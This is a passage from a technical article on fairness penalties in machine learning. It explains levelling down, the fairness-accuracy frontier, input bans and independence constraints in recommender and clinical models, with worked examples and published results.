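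With the value penalty, this difference can make a little levelling down worthwhile at any penalty weight. Suppose a model underestimates group B's ratings of a film by d stars on average, while its predictions for group A are right on average. Lowering all of group A's predictions for that film by δ stars reduces the gap between the groups' average errors from d to d − δ and adds δ² to group A's squared error. Because δ² shrinks faster than δ, the fall in the penalty outweighs the added error when δ is small enough.

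The harm can still be small. Suppose that group A supplies three quarters of the ratings, all films have equally many ratings, and group B's predictions stay fixed. With Yao and Huang's smoothed penalty and a weight of 1, the best choice of δ is d/1.75. If d is 0.2 stars, δ is about 0.11 stars, which adds 0.013 to group A's squared error on the film. This fits their MovieLens result, in which overall error hardly changed.

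Sometimes researchers raise the lower training error on purpose. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) studies models that must work under conditions absent from their training data. Each group is the data collected under one condition, and the training objective can put a negative weight on every group's error except the highest. With two groups, this amounts to a penalty on the absolute gap between their errors.

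In one experiment, a network learned to classify coloured handwritten digits. In the training data, a digit's colour predicted its label better than its shape did, but the strength of that link differed between the two training groups. A strong penalty on differences in error between the groups led the network to ignore colour and use shape. Its training error rose, but it performed better on new data in which the link between colour and label was reversed.

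A recommender could benefit in the same way if it relied on a pattern that later broke down. Predicting held-out ratings of the same kind as the training ratings is a different goal, because the pattern still holds in them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* also describes a serious drawback. The penalty does not distinguish a group the model fits badly from a group with noisier data, so it can force the model to predict equally badly for everyone, even where accurate predictions are possible.

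### When the training gap disappears

Zietlow and colleagues explain levelling down on new data by splitting each group's error into three parts. Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction, because people with identical records can have different outcomes. Bias is the error of the model's typical prediction across many possible training samples. It is large when the model is too simple for the task. Variance is the extra error that arises because the model saw one particular sample and would have predicted differently after training on another. The gap on new data is then

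$$\left|(\text{noise}_A+\text{bias}_A+\text{variance}_A)-(\text{noise}_B+\text{bias}_B+\text{variance}_B)\right|$$

Strictly, the formula multiplies noise and variance by factors that depend on how one measures error, but the argument does not depend on them.

In a simple model, noise and bias usually make up most of the error. They also contribute to the error on the training data, so the training gap is a reasonable estimate of the gap on new data, and penalising the training gap should reduce the gap on new data too.

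Large image-recognition networks, by contrast, can fit their training images almost perfectly, even if researchers assign the labels at random, so bias is close to zero for both groups. Noise, as the formula defines it, is also absent from most image collections, because each photograph has only one recorded label and there is no disagreement to measure. The error gap on new photographs is therefore mostly the difference between the groups' variances. A penalty computed on the training photographs cannot measure that difference, because both groups' training errors are near zero.

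Yet published methods do narrow the gap on new photographs. Zietlow and colleagues argue that these methods often do so by damaging the model. They suggest that a penalty may add noise to training updates, and that other methods may train on unsuitable synthetic images or stop training too early.

A simple calculation shows how damage can narrow an error gap. Suppose a rating model has a squared error of 0.4 for group A and 0.7 for group B, and that predicting the overall average for everyone would give an error of 1.0 for both. If an engineer replaces a randomly chosen half of the predictions with that average, the errors become

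$$\tfrac12(0.4)+\tfrac12(1.0)=0.70,\qquad \tfrac12(0.7)+\tfrac12(1.0)=0.85$$

The gap falls from 0.30 to 0.15, but both groups are worse off. Replacing every prediction with the average would remove the gap, because the average predicts both groups' ratings equally well. If group B's ratings varied more than group A's, a gap would remain even then.

Some fairness measures have no such limit. The true positive rate, for example, is the share of people with a given attribute, such as wearing glasses, whom the model labels as having it. A model that assigns labels at random gives every group the same true positive rate, however much the groups differ.

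### Results on photographs of celebrities

Zietlow and colleagues tested existing fairness methods on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The models had to recognise 13 attributes, such as smiling, grey hair or glasses. The two groups were people labelled male in the data set and everyone else. Because the methods came from different research projects, they compared each one with the ordinary model built with the same code.

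The table shows averages over the 13 attributes, in per cent, with the better-served group first. The gap is the difference between the true positive rates.

| Model | Accuracy | True positive rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model 1 | 94.46 / 90.14 | 73.88 / 61.34 | 12.54 |
| With a gap penalty | 94.42 / 87.86 | 56.11 / 52.34 | 3.77 |
| With synthetic images | 94.03 / 89.85 | 70.36 / 61.25 | 9.11 |
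| Ordinary model 2 | 93.66 / 89.52 | 72.29 / 57.09 | 15.20 |
| With reweighted examples | 93.35 / 89.06 | 67.41 / 59.74 | 7.67 |
| Domain-independent | 93.04 / 88.93 | 75.61 / 66.05 | 9.56 |
| Ordinary model 3 | 93.85 / 91.44 | 80.89 / 72.92 | 7.97 |
| FairMixup | 90.42 / 86.36 | 47.85 / 44.27 | 3.58 |

The gap penalty acted on the difference between the groups' average scores among people who had the attribute, a close stand-in for the true positive rate. It cut the gap by 70%, but it left the better-served group with a true positive rate of 56.11%, lower than the worse-served group's 61.34% before the penalty. The penalty also widened the accuracy gap from 4.32 to 6.56 percentage points, because accuracy hardly changed for the better-served group and fell by more than two points for the other.

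FairMixup, which penalises changes in the model's output as an image from one group is blended into an image from the other, had a similar effect. It more than halved the gap but also reduced the better-served group's true positive rate from 80.89% to 47.85%.

The other results are less uniform. Reweighting the training examples raised the lower true positive rate and reduced the higher one, which is a transfer between the groups on that measure. The domain-independent model, which gives each group its own final classifier, raised both rates. Accuracy still fell for both groups under both methods, so the models must have made more mistakes about people without the attribute. Some of these losses were less than half a percentage point. But none of the existing methods improved accuracy for the worst-served group, even though Zietlow and colleagues took each model's results from the point in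 training when that group's accuracy was highest.

These experiments show that levelling down happened, but they do not identify its cause. When the penalty is strong, reducing the better-served group's true positive rate can lower the penalised loss, as in the worked example. Distinguishing this explanation from the variance argument would require each group's training error as well as the published figures, which come from held-out photographs. The variance argument, however, could explain why methods without a gap penalty also reduced accuracy.

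### Evidence from simpler models

If the variance argument is right, fairness methods should more often help the worse-served group when the data are noisy and the model cannot fit them perfectly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight methods on tables of personal data with outcomes such as income, credit and reoffending. They ran each method 20 times on each of 32 tasks. The tasks used four kinds of model and defined groups by a single attribute, such as sex or race.

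The disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose significantly in 142 of the 256 combinations of method and task and fell in 11. The advantaged group's rate fell in 130 and rose in 19. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern and contrast it with the levelling down that others had found in work on images and text.

The contrast agrees with the variance argument, but it isn't a clean test, because the counts combine all four kinds of model, from simpler ones to random forests and neural networks, which can fit training data closely. The false positive rate for the disadvantaged group also rose in 156 of the 256 combinations. Its members received more favourable decisions, both correct and incorrect. That may well benefit people who want a loan, but it doesn't mean the predictions became more accurate. In a recommender, overestimating how much someone will enjoy a film is an error.

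Some of the advantaged group's losses also seem to have been avoidable. When Chen and colleagues applied the most effective of the eight methods only to the disadvantaged group, it helped that group without harming the advantaged group or overall performance.

Levelling down can also happen in simple models. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) used logistic regression for four prediction tasks based on US census surveys. One fairness method set a separate decision threshold for each group to equalise true positive and false positive rates. It reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. On a measure that gives the two outcomes equal weight, the losses were 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 points for the worst-served group.

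This result can be explained without variance. The model can achieve only a limited set of true and false positive rates for each group, and equal rates must be achievable for every group. The method therefore has to bring the other groups down towards the group for which the model works worst. Tomar also found that these losses would be easy to catch. Of the cases where the method narrowed a gap by at least one percentage point, only 1.7% kept accuracy within one point of the ordinary model's.

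Other work confirms one step of the variance argument, that fairness in training may not carry over to new data. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, with and without three kinds of fairness penalty. In every case, the difference between men's and women's average predictions was larger on new defendants than in training, especially with few training records. Some penalties doubled this increase compared with ordinary training.

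Laakom and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the discrepancy. The limit grows with how strongly the model depends on its particular training sample, and with

$$\frac{1}{n_A+2}+\frac{1}{n_B+2}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of training records in each group. For 1,000 records split equally, this expression is about 0.0040. If one group has 900 records and the other has 100, it is about 0.0109, or 2.7 times as large. The gap in training is thus a less reliable guide when one group is small. These results concern differences in average predictions, and the authors extend their analysis to differences in true and false positive rates, but they do not study the gap in rating error.

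### From photographs to ratings and exam scores

Zietlow and colleagues studied image networks, so applying their argument to factor models is an inference. How well it applies depends largely on the number of observations per user.

The student data that Ahn and colleagues use contain 11,742 exam scores for 3,248 students, an average of 3.6 each. About 80% of the scores are available for training, which leaves fewer than three per student on average. A rank-10 CP model has ten learned numbers for each student. Once the vectors for the courses and exams are fixed, each predicted score is a weighted sum of the student's ten numbers. Matching three scores therefore means solving three equations with ten unknowns, which normally have infinitely many exact solutions.

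Without regularisation, the model could match almost every training score for students with and without disabilities. The training gap would then be close to zero and give almost no information about the gap on the remaining scores. The model would resemble an image network in this respect, though it is far smaller.

The MovieLens selection used in the earlier experiments, by contrast, has about 150 ratings per user, so a model with ten numbers for each user cannot match them all. Considerable training error remains, and a penalty on the training gap can act on it. The same method could therefore behave differently on the two data sets.

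Ordinary regularisation weakens the comparison with image networks, because the charge for large numbers prevents an exact fit. Suppose, to take the simplest case, that a model has a single number for each student, which is its prediction of how far the student scores above average. A student's n training scores are all one point above average. If the charge is β times the square of the number, the best value is n/(n + β), which leaves a training error of

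$$1-\frac{n}{n+\beta}=\frac{\beta}{n+\beta}$$

With β = 1, the error is 0.25 for a student with three scores and 0.03 for a student with thirty. Regularisation thus leaves more training error for students with few scores. If one group has fewer scores per student, a training gap can remain for the penalty to reduce. Regularisation also lowers variance. Ahn and colleagues tuned the strength of regularisation for every method and data set, so their models may have been far from a perfect fit. They do not report the training errors, which would show how close the fit was.

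Groups also differ in how noisy their data is. People may rate the same film differently on different days, and a student may do unusually well or badly in one exam. The gap on held-out ratings or scores can therefore reflect differences in how predictable the groups are, as well as differences in variance. No penalty can remove the error that noise causes in the worse-served group's predictions, so it can only add error to the other group's.

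Collecting data on more users might not solve the problem. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives two conditions under which a gap between average predictions in training will carry over to the wider population. No group can be vanishingly small, and the model's dependence on its sample must grow more slowly than the sample. Factor models may fail the second condition when users have few observations. Each new student adds about three training scores but also ten numbers to learn, so the model may depend on its sample as heavily as before. More scores per student would help, because each student's ten numbers would then be fitted to more data.

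The gap penalty that Ahn and colleagues tested narrowed the gap by raising both groups' errors, as expected from the variance argument. But penalty weights that were too large, or poorly completed training, could have produced the same result. Comparing each group's training and held-out errors at several penalty weights would help to separate these explanations. If group A's training error rises as λ increases while group B's does not improve, the objective itself favours worse predictions. If both training errors stay near zero while both held-out errors rise, the problem is in how the model generalises.

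## When equal accuracy requires worse predictions for both groups

In the worked example above, a strong gap penalty raised both groups' errors even though training found the exact minimum every time. Better training would not have helped, because no setting of that model gave lower errors with an equally small gap. In other cases a better model exists, and levelling down is a mistake. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2021; final version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2026) shows that which case applies depends on the information available for prediction.

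### The fairness-accuracy frontier

In their model, an algorithm is a rule that turns recorded facts about a person (the inputs) into a decision, such as whether to treat a patient. Each decision has a loss, for example 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and a group's error is the average loss among its members. The designer chooses from a fixed set of algorithms and may also pick between two of them at random for each person.

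Every algorithm produces a pair of errors, one for each group. On the earlier graph of group B's error against group A's, these pairs form an area called the feasible set. Choosing at random between two algorithms gives a point on the straight line between their pairs, so the area has no holes or dents.

One pair of group errors dominates another if neither group's error is higher, the gap is no larger, and at least one of these three numbers is smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the feasible pairs that no other feasible pair dominates. Pareto efficiency depends only on the two errors, so a pair can be on this frontier without being Pareto-efficient. Both of its errors can be higher than necessary if every feasible pair with lower errors has a larger gap.

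Designers with very different values can accept this rule. A utilitarian designer minimises overall error. A Rawlsian designer, named after the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the larger of the two group errors. An egalitarian designer minimises the gap between them and uses overall error only to break ties. Liang and colleagues don't say which designer is right, and the moral question of whether egalitarian preferences are defensible is left for later. They do point out that some people have these preferences. In one experiment on dividing money, 31% of participants favoured more equal divisions even when another division would have made someone better off and nobody worse off.

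The gap penalty also fits this framework, because its objective, $E+\lambda D$, puts a positive weight on each group's error and a further weight on the gap. Liang and colleagues prove that the frontier consists of all the pairs that minimise an objective of this form for some choice of weights. Minimising $E+\lambda D$ exactly therefore always gives a point on the frontier. Whether that involves levelling down depends on the frontier's shape.

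### Balanced and skewed inputs

To find the shape, take the algorithm that gives group A its lowest possible error and the one that does the same for group B. Inputs are group-balanced if each group has the lower error under its own best algorithm. They are group-skewed towards A if group A has the lower error under both. (If the two groups' errors are equal under both algorithms, the inputs count as balanced.)

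The fairness-accuracy frontier is the ordinary Pareto frontier when inputs are balanced, but when they are skewed towards group A, it also includes the stretch from group B's best algorithm to the algorithm with the smallest gap between the two groups' errors. Both errors rise along this stretch, but group A's rises faster.

From any point inside the feasible set on the graph, the designer can lower both groups' errors by the same small amount without changing the gap between them, so only points on the set's edge can be on the frontier. Between the two groups' best algorithms, the lower edge is the Pareto frontier, where lowering one group's error raises the other's. Beyond group B's best algorithm, the edge turns upwards and both errors rise.

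If the inputs are balanced, group A already has the higher error at this turning point. From any point beyond it, the designer could narrow the gap by lowering group A's error alone, so no such point is on the frontier. If the inputs are skewed towards A, group B still has the higher error at the turning point. Going further narrows the gap, and no feasible pair of lower errors has as small a gap.

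For yes-or-no decisions, Liang and colleagues also describe how the best algorithm changes along the frontier. Starting from group A's best algorithm, the designer first reverses decisions where the groups' interests conflict. On the extra stretch, no such decisions remain, so the designer reverses decisions that were right, on average, for both groups, beginning with those whose reversal harms group A most relative to group B.

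A designer who accepts the dominance rule could therefore choose to narrow the gap by raising both errors only if the inputs are skewed. With balanced inputs, no such designer would choose this, however much weight they put on fairness.

A small change to the earlier worked example makes it balanced. Let the errors be

$$E_A=0.10+0.1t^2,\qquad E_B=0.15+0.1(t-1)^2$$

At t = 0, which is best for group A, the errors are 0.10 and 0.25. At t = 1, which is best for group B, they are 0.20 and 0.15. Each group does better under its own best setting. If group A again supplies 80% of the data, the gap penalty has these effects:

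| Penalty weight λ | Setting t | Error, group A | Error, group B | Gap | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.104 | 0.214 | 0.110 | 0.126 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.116 | 0.186 | 0.070 | 0.130 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.136 | 0.166 | 0.030 | 0.142 |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0 | 0.156 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0 | 0.156 |

The penalty raises group A's error and lowers group B's until both equal 0.156. A larger penalty does no further harm, because raising t past this point would make group A's error the larger one and reopen the gap. In the skewed example, by contrast, the errors met only at 0.500, above both groups' original errors.

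The previous section's guarantee against levelling down holds for any inputs, but only when the penalty weight is below the smaller group's share of the data. With balanced inputs and exact optimisation, it holds at every penalty weight.

With balanced inputs, the Rawlsian and egalitarian designers also always make the same choice, which in this example is t = 0.75. With skewed inputs, the Rawlsian chooses the algorithm with the lowest error for the worse-served group, while the egalitarian raises both groups' errors further to make the gap between them as small as possible.

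### When skew is likely

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, give a condition for balance when one linear model must make predictions for two groups. Each group's outcomes follow its own linear formula plus noise, and the noise sets the lowest error possible for that group. If group B's outcomes are noisier, the inputs are balanced when the difference in noise is no larger than the extra error group A would have under group B's best model.

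The same comparison applies to the examples with a single setting t. In the balanced example, the groups' lowest errors differ by 0.05, and moving to group B's best setting adds 0.10 to group A's error, which is more than that gap. In the skewed example, the lowest errors differ by 0.30, so adding 0.10 is not enough to close the gap.

Two kinds of difference between groups therefore have opposite effects. Balance is more likely if the groups need different formulas, as men and women might if their tastes in films differ, because a designer can then favour either group by choosing its formula. Skew is more likely if one group is harder to predict under any formula. This could happen if one group's film ratings are noisier, perhaps because its members more often share an account with their families.

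In the extreme case, group membership adds nothing to a prediction once the inputs are known, so the same algorithm is best for both groups. If its errors differ between the groups, the only way to narrow the gap is to make predictions worse for both. The errors can differ even when the inputs mean the same thing for everyone, for example if one group contains more people whose outcomes are hard to predict.

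Inputs can also be less informative for one group because of how institutions record them. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that past healthcare costs predict health needs better for White patients than for Black patients in the United States. In records for 522,105 primary care patients, *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* found that the availability and completeness of family medical histories differed significantly by sex, race, ethnicity and language.

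Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied the prediction of bowel cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Fewer Black participants than White participants reported a family history (5.9% against 8.4%), although more of them developed the disease within ten years. More Black participants also said they didn't know their family history. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for White participants but had no detectable effect for Black participants. Poor recording is a likely reason, though Zink and colleagues note that other statistical effects may contribute.

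Recording a group's data less reliably doesn't necessarily skew the inputs. It raises the lowest error the group can have, but it can also change the group's best formula, because an unreliable input should get less weight. Whether the inputs are skewed depends on which effect is larger, which researchers have to measure.

### Two sets of healthcare data

Liang and colleagues did so for two public data sets. In the first, which covers 48,784 patients, the task was to predict who would have more than six active chronic illnesses in the following year. In the second, which has 101,766 records of patients with diabetes, it was to predict who would return to hospital. For each group, they trained a random forest, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, to make as few errors as possible on that group. They then measured both groups' errors on held-out data.

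| Task | Algorithm best for | Error, Black patients or women | Error, White patients or men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic illness | Black patients | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| Chronic illness | White patients | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Return to hospital | Women | 39.3% | 39.4% |
| Return to hospital | Men | 39.3% | 39.3% |

The inputs for chronic illness were skewed towards White patients, whose error was less than half the other group's under either algorithm. Errors were far higher in the diabetes data, but women and men had almost the same error under both algorithms, so high error and unfairness are separate problems.

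Liang and colleagues then estimated the frontiers for linear algorithms. In the diabetes data, there was almost no conflict between fairness and accuracy. In the illness data, the best algorithms for the two groups were nearly the same, so most of the frontier was the stretch on which both errors rise. An algorithm with equal errors was available, but it would have made more mistakes overall than assuming that no patient had high needs. Few hospitals would want to pay that much for equality. (The estimates rely on an approximation that is easier to compute than counting mistakes directly, so a better search might find somewhat lower errors.)

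If the designer may use a separate algorithm for each group, both groups can have their lowest possible errors at the same time. Along the whole frontier, the worse-served group keeps its lowest error, and only the better-served group's error rises. In the illness data, equal errors would then require worse predictions for White patients but not for Black patients, which is mild rather than extreme levelling down.

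A factor model is close to this case because its separate user vectors let it change one group's predictions with little effect on the other's. If the two groups' lowest errors differ, the inputs are therefore likely to be skewed, so the reassuring result for balanced inputs may seldom apply to recommenders.

### Banning group identity and other inputs

The person who cares about fairness often doesn't choose the algorithm. A hospital may want as few wrong diagnoses as possible, while a regulator also wants similar accuracy across groups but controls only the inputs. In Liang and colleagues' model, the regulator can ban an input, make it coarser or add noise to it. The hospital then chooses the algorithm that minimises a weighted sum of the group errors. Administrators at the University of California, Berkeley made an input coarser in 1997, when they reported applicants' test scores to the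 law school only as intervals.

Controlling the inputs can be almost as powerful as controlling the algorithm. For a yes-or-no decision, the regulator can reduce all the inputs to a single recommendation for each patient. The hospital will follow the recommendations if they give it a lower weighted error than deciding with no information. The regulator can therefore reach any point on the frontier that meets this condition. Every point met it in the diabetes data, but in the illness data the point with equal errors did not, because it was worse for the hospital than deciding with no information.

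Liang and colleagues use an invented example to show why a regulator might ban a useful input. Two groups are the same size, and half of each group needs treatment. A test is always right for group A but right only 60% of the time for group B. With no test, the hospital can only guess, and both errors are 0.5. If the regulator passes on a share s of the test's information, the errors are

$$E_A=0.5-0.5s,\qquad E_B=0.5-0.1s$$

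The gap is 0.4s, so any information widens it. An egalitarian regulator would ban the test, even though it lowers both groups' errors.

If the regulator can use group membership, it can add noise to group A's test results alone. Both groups then have an error of 0.4, which is better for everyone than the ban. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that when the regulator can use group identity, banning another input leaves every designer worse off if that input would change the best decision for some members of each group. The proof assumes that the hospital would prefer either group's best algorithm to having no information. Banning group identity itself leaves every designer worse off if the remaining inputs are strictly balanced, meaning that each group has a strictly lower error under its own best algorithm.

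These results compare a ban with the best possible use of the input, which may be very different from full disclosure. If the hospital in the example received the test results and group identities unaltered, the errors would be 0 and 0.4, and the egalitarian regulator would still prefer the ban. Adding noise to group A's results is also levelling down compared with full disclosure, since it raises group A's error without lowering group B's. For a regulator who minimises $E+\lambda D$, the noise is worthwhile only if λ is at least group A's share of the population, which is also the threshold at which a gap penalty begins to favour a higher error for group A.

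The law can rule out such options. As Fallah and colleagues explain, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lending decisions based on race or sex, and lawyers commonly interpret it as forbidding separate models for different groups. Liang and colleagues suggest that, because US universities can no longer consider race in admissions, some that care strongly about fairness may have reason to ignore test scores as well.

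Using the bowel cancer data, Zink and colleagues compared a model that ignored race with one that included it and let the importance of family history differ by race. They scored each model by the chance that it gave a person who developed cancer a higher predicted risk than a person who did not. Including race raised this score from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants and left it almost unchanged for White participants, at 0.612 and 0.613.

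Including race improved accuracy only slightly but had a larger effect on who might be screened. The model without race underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants'. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, including race raised the Black share from 66.1% to 74.4%. Accuracy by this measure also differed little between the groups under either model, so one badly recorded input had not produced a large gap.

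### From given inputs to learned vectors

The theory takes the inputs as given and assumes that the designer can find the best algorithm. But a factor model learns its vectors from sparse ratings, and training can stop at a poor local minimum, where small changes don't help but a very different set of vectors would. Both groups' errors can then be higher than necessary, whatever the shape of the frontier. Algorithms in use can also fall short of the frontier. Molinari (2025), in *Inference for an algorithmic fairness-accuracy frontier*, re-evaluated algorithms for managing hospital care and found alternatives that were both fairer and more accurate.

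Liang and colleagues also assume that the designer knows the whole population, whereas real designers have only a sample. Fallah and colleagues show that the resulting errors can fall unevenly on the two groups. A model estimated from limited data may be only slightly worse on the designer's weighted average, even though one group's error has risen and the other's has fallen. Collecting the same number of observations from each group doesn't solve this. In a simulation with 30 observations per group and 15 inputs, limited data did more harm to the group whose inputs varied more.

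Another problem is that people choose what to watch and rate, so the known ratings may be a poor guide to how they would rate everything else. Lenders face a similar difficulty because they see repayments only from people who received loans. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the frontier to cases where researchers observe outcomes only for a selected part of the population.

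Other assumptions matter less. The frontier still has the same two possible shapes if the designer measures unfairness by the ratio of the two groups' errors instead of the difference between them, although it can become longer. For more than two groups, Liang and colleagues expect a similar result if fairness means bringing each group's error closer to the average, but they don't prove it.

The frontier describes the best choices for a given set of inputs, so better data can also move it, making lower errors possible for both groups. If better records reduced group B's lowest error in the skewed example from 0.40 to 0.15, the example would become the balanced one, and the groups could have equal errors of 0.156 instead of 0.500. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that, for models whose predicted probabilities are correct on average across the population, improving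 accuracy reduces total unfairness, as measured by several common metrics together. It also finds that a fairness method that leaves such a model's accuracy unchanged can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another.

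## Removing group information from the latent factors

A factor model can learn a user's gender from ratings alone, as the gender-like factor in the Netflix data illustrates. *LEGO* (2025) notes that race and age can enter users' vectors in the same way, even though the training data do not list them. Many researchers therefore aim for independence, which means that neither the predictions nor the learned vectors should reveal which group a user belongs to, regardless of what the group's members like.

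A gap penalty compares the two groups' prediction errors, which requires the true ratings, while an independence penalty compares only the groups' predictions. If predicted ratings have the same distribution in both groups, the model satisfies statistical parity, also called demographic parity.

Withholding group membership from the model does not remove group information from the latent factors, because other data can act as a proxy for it. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) gives the example of a job recommender that ignores applicants' race but uses their home addresses, which can reveal race where racial groups live in different areas.

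### What independence costs

Suppose everyone in group A would rate a course 3 stars, everyone in group B would rate it 4, and group A supplies 80% of the ratings. A model could predict every rating exactly, but its predictions would reveal each user's group. The table compares that model with two others, each of which predicts a single rating for everyone. Each group's error is the absolute difference, in stars, between its predicted and actual ratings.

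| Prediction for A / B | Independent? | Error, group A | Error, group B | Gap | Overall squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 4 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.2 / 3.2 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 3.5 / 3.5 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

A prediction of 3.2 gives the lowest overall squared error possible under independence, but it creates a 0.6-star error gap between groups that had none before. A prediction of 3.5 removes the gap but increases the overall squared error, and both groups get less accurate predictions than they did from the accurate model.

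In both independent models, the two group errors add up to 1 star, which is the difference between the groups' true averages. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proved that no method can do better. Under statistical parity, the groups' average absolute errors satisfy

$$E_A+E_B\ge\left|\bar y_A-\bar y_B\right|$$

where $\bar y_A$ and $\bar y_B$ are the groups' average true ratings. At least one group must therefore have an error of half the difference or more. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) gives a similar limit for yes-or-no predictions and points out that a requirement of equal error rates, by contrast, never rules out a perfect predictor.

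Real ratings are noisy, so errors may exceed Zhao's limit even without independence. The increase in error caused by independence is easier to see in squared error. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) derives the most accurate predictions that satisfy parity when the model may use group membership. Each person keeps their rank within their own group. For example, a woman whose predicted rating is higher than 90% of women's gets the average of the women's and men's 90th percentiles, weighted by each group's share of the data.

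If the groups' best predictions differ only by a constant d, this rule moves group A's predictions by $w_Bd$ and group B's by $w_Ad$. Overall squared error rises by

$$w_A(w_Bd)^2+w_B(w_Ad)^2=w_Aw_Bd^2$$

Independence moves the smaller group's predictions further. In the MovieLens data, women rated musicals 0.21 stars higher than men and supplied about a quarter of all ratings. If that difference were constant, independence would add only 0.008 to a typical model's overall squared error of about 0.9, but it would add 0.025 to women's error and 0.003 to men's. Zhao likewise warns that a minority can lose accuracy while overall accuracy hardly seems to change.

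The loss of accuracy depends on the square of the difference removed, so halving the difference reduces accuracy by a quarter as much as removing it altogether. In *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) consider exact parity too restrictive for some uses and let the designer choose how far apart the groups' predictions may be.

When tastes do not differ by group, independence need not reduce accuracy, but it does not guarantee equal errors. Suppose half of each group would rate a film 3 stars and the other half 4. A model predicts every rating in group A correctly and swaps the two ratings for everyone in group B. Both groups have the same mix of predictions, so parity is perfect, yet every prediction is correct in group A and off by 1 star in group B.

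The two goals sometimes coincide. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) finds that removing group information leads to similar accuracy for the two groups if their best decision rules are close. In *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) construct a rule that satisfies demographic parity and equalises group error without using group membership, where error is measured as the distance from the best prediction that ignores the group. They advise against using the rule in practice because it relies on guessing each person's group from other facts and treats people who resemble the other group as if they belonged to it.

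### Matching the distributions of predicted ratings

In recommendation, much of the work on independence comes from Kamishima and his co-authors. Their early penalty compared only the groups' average predictions. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendation Independence*, added penalties that also take account of how widely the predictions vary. The training objective has the form

$$\text{prediction loss}+\lambda\,\text{dependence}+\beta\,\text{regularisation}$$

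and *Beyond Personalization* describes three ways to measure the dependence:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean matching | $(\bar{\hat y}_A-\bar{\hat y}_B)^2$ |
| Bhattacharyya distance | $-\ln\int\sqrt{p_A(\hat y)\,p_B(\hat y)}\,d\hat y$ |
| Mutual information | $H(\hat y)-w_AH(\hat y\mid A)-w_BH(\hat y\mid B)$ |

Mean matching is the squared difference between the groups' average predictions. The Bhattacharyya distance depends on the overlap between the two distributions, $p_A$ and $p_B$, and is zero if they are identical. Mutual information is how much knowing someone's group reduces uncertainty about their predicted rating. Entropy, H, measures this uncertainty, and Kamishima and colleagues calculate it as if predictions followed a normal distribution.

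Suppose predictions for both groups average 3.5 stars and follow normal distributions, but their standard deviation is 0.5 stars for group A and 1 star for group B. The mean-matching penalty is zero, so it does not change the predictions. The Bhattacharyya distance is 0.11, and penalising it would bring the standard deviations closer together.

According to the survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), Kamishima and colleagues tested their method on three data sets, each with a different sensitive feature. The feature can describe items instead of users, as in one example in *Beyond Personalization* that compares films released before and after 1990. An ordinary model gave the older films higher ratings, and the penalty brought the two groups' rating distributions much closer together.

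None of these measures uses the true ratings, so a model can score perfectly on them regardless of its group errors. The goals can also conflict. On the simulated course ratings described earlier, the penalty on non-parity increased all four measures of unequal error.

Kamishima and colleagues also tried building independence between ratings and group membership into a probabilistic model, but the results were less fair than with a penalty. The model treats each rating as a random draw, and the draws were independent of group membership. However, the recommender used the model's expected ratings, which could still depend on group membership.

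### Separating group information in a tensor model

In *Fairness-Aware Tensor-Based Recommendation*, Zhu, Hu and Caverlee (2018) remove group information from the latent factors. Their method, FATR, uses a CP model. In their main experiment, it recommends experts to follow on Twitter, grouped as white and non-white.

Ordinary training spreads information about an expert's race across all the numbers in the expert's vector. FATR reserves the last two numbers for race and fixes them at (1, 0) for white experts and (0, 1) for non-white experts. Training adjusts the two matching numbers in the user and topic vectors as usual, so these positions can capture differences between the groups.

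Some group information can remain in the other positions, so FATR adds a penalty. Let S be the table of fixed group numbers, with a row for each expert, and let V be the table of the experts' other, learned numbers. Training minimises

$$\|X-\hat X\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|S^\top V\|^2+\text{regularisation}$$

where X is the tensor of preferences and $\hat X$ is the model's version of it. The middle term is zero when every column of V is orthogonal to both columns of S, meaning that multiplying the two columns entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero. After training, FATR deletes the two group positions from every vector and makes its recommendations from the rest.

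Since S contains only ones and zeros, orthogonality means that each column of V sums to zero over the white experts and over the non-white experts. After FATR deletes the group positions, a user's average prediction for any topic is therefore the same for both groups.

The Twitter data cover 589 users, 252 experts and 10 topics. Zhu and colleagues used software to infer the experts' race from photographs and counted 126 white and 126 non-white experts. White experts received 11,612 of the 16,867 recorded links from users. The researchers held out 30% of the data and averaged the results of three runs. The table gives precision and recall for the 15 experts recommended to each user. Recall is the share of the experts a user followed in the held-out data who were among those 15. The last two columns measure how much predicted ratings differed between the groups.

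| Model | Recall | Precision | Difference in distributions | Difference in averages |
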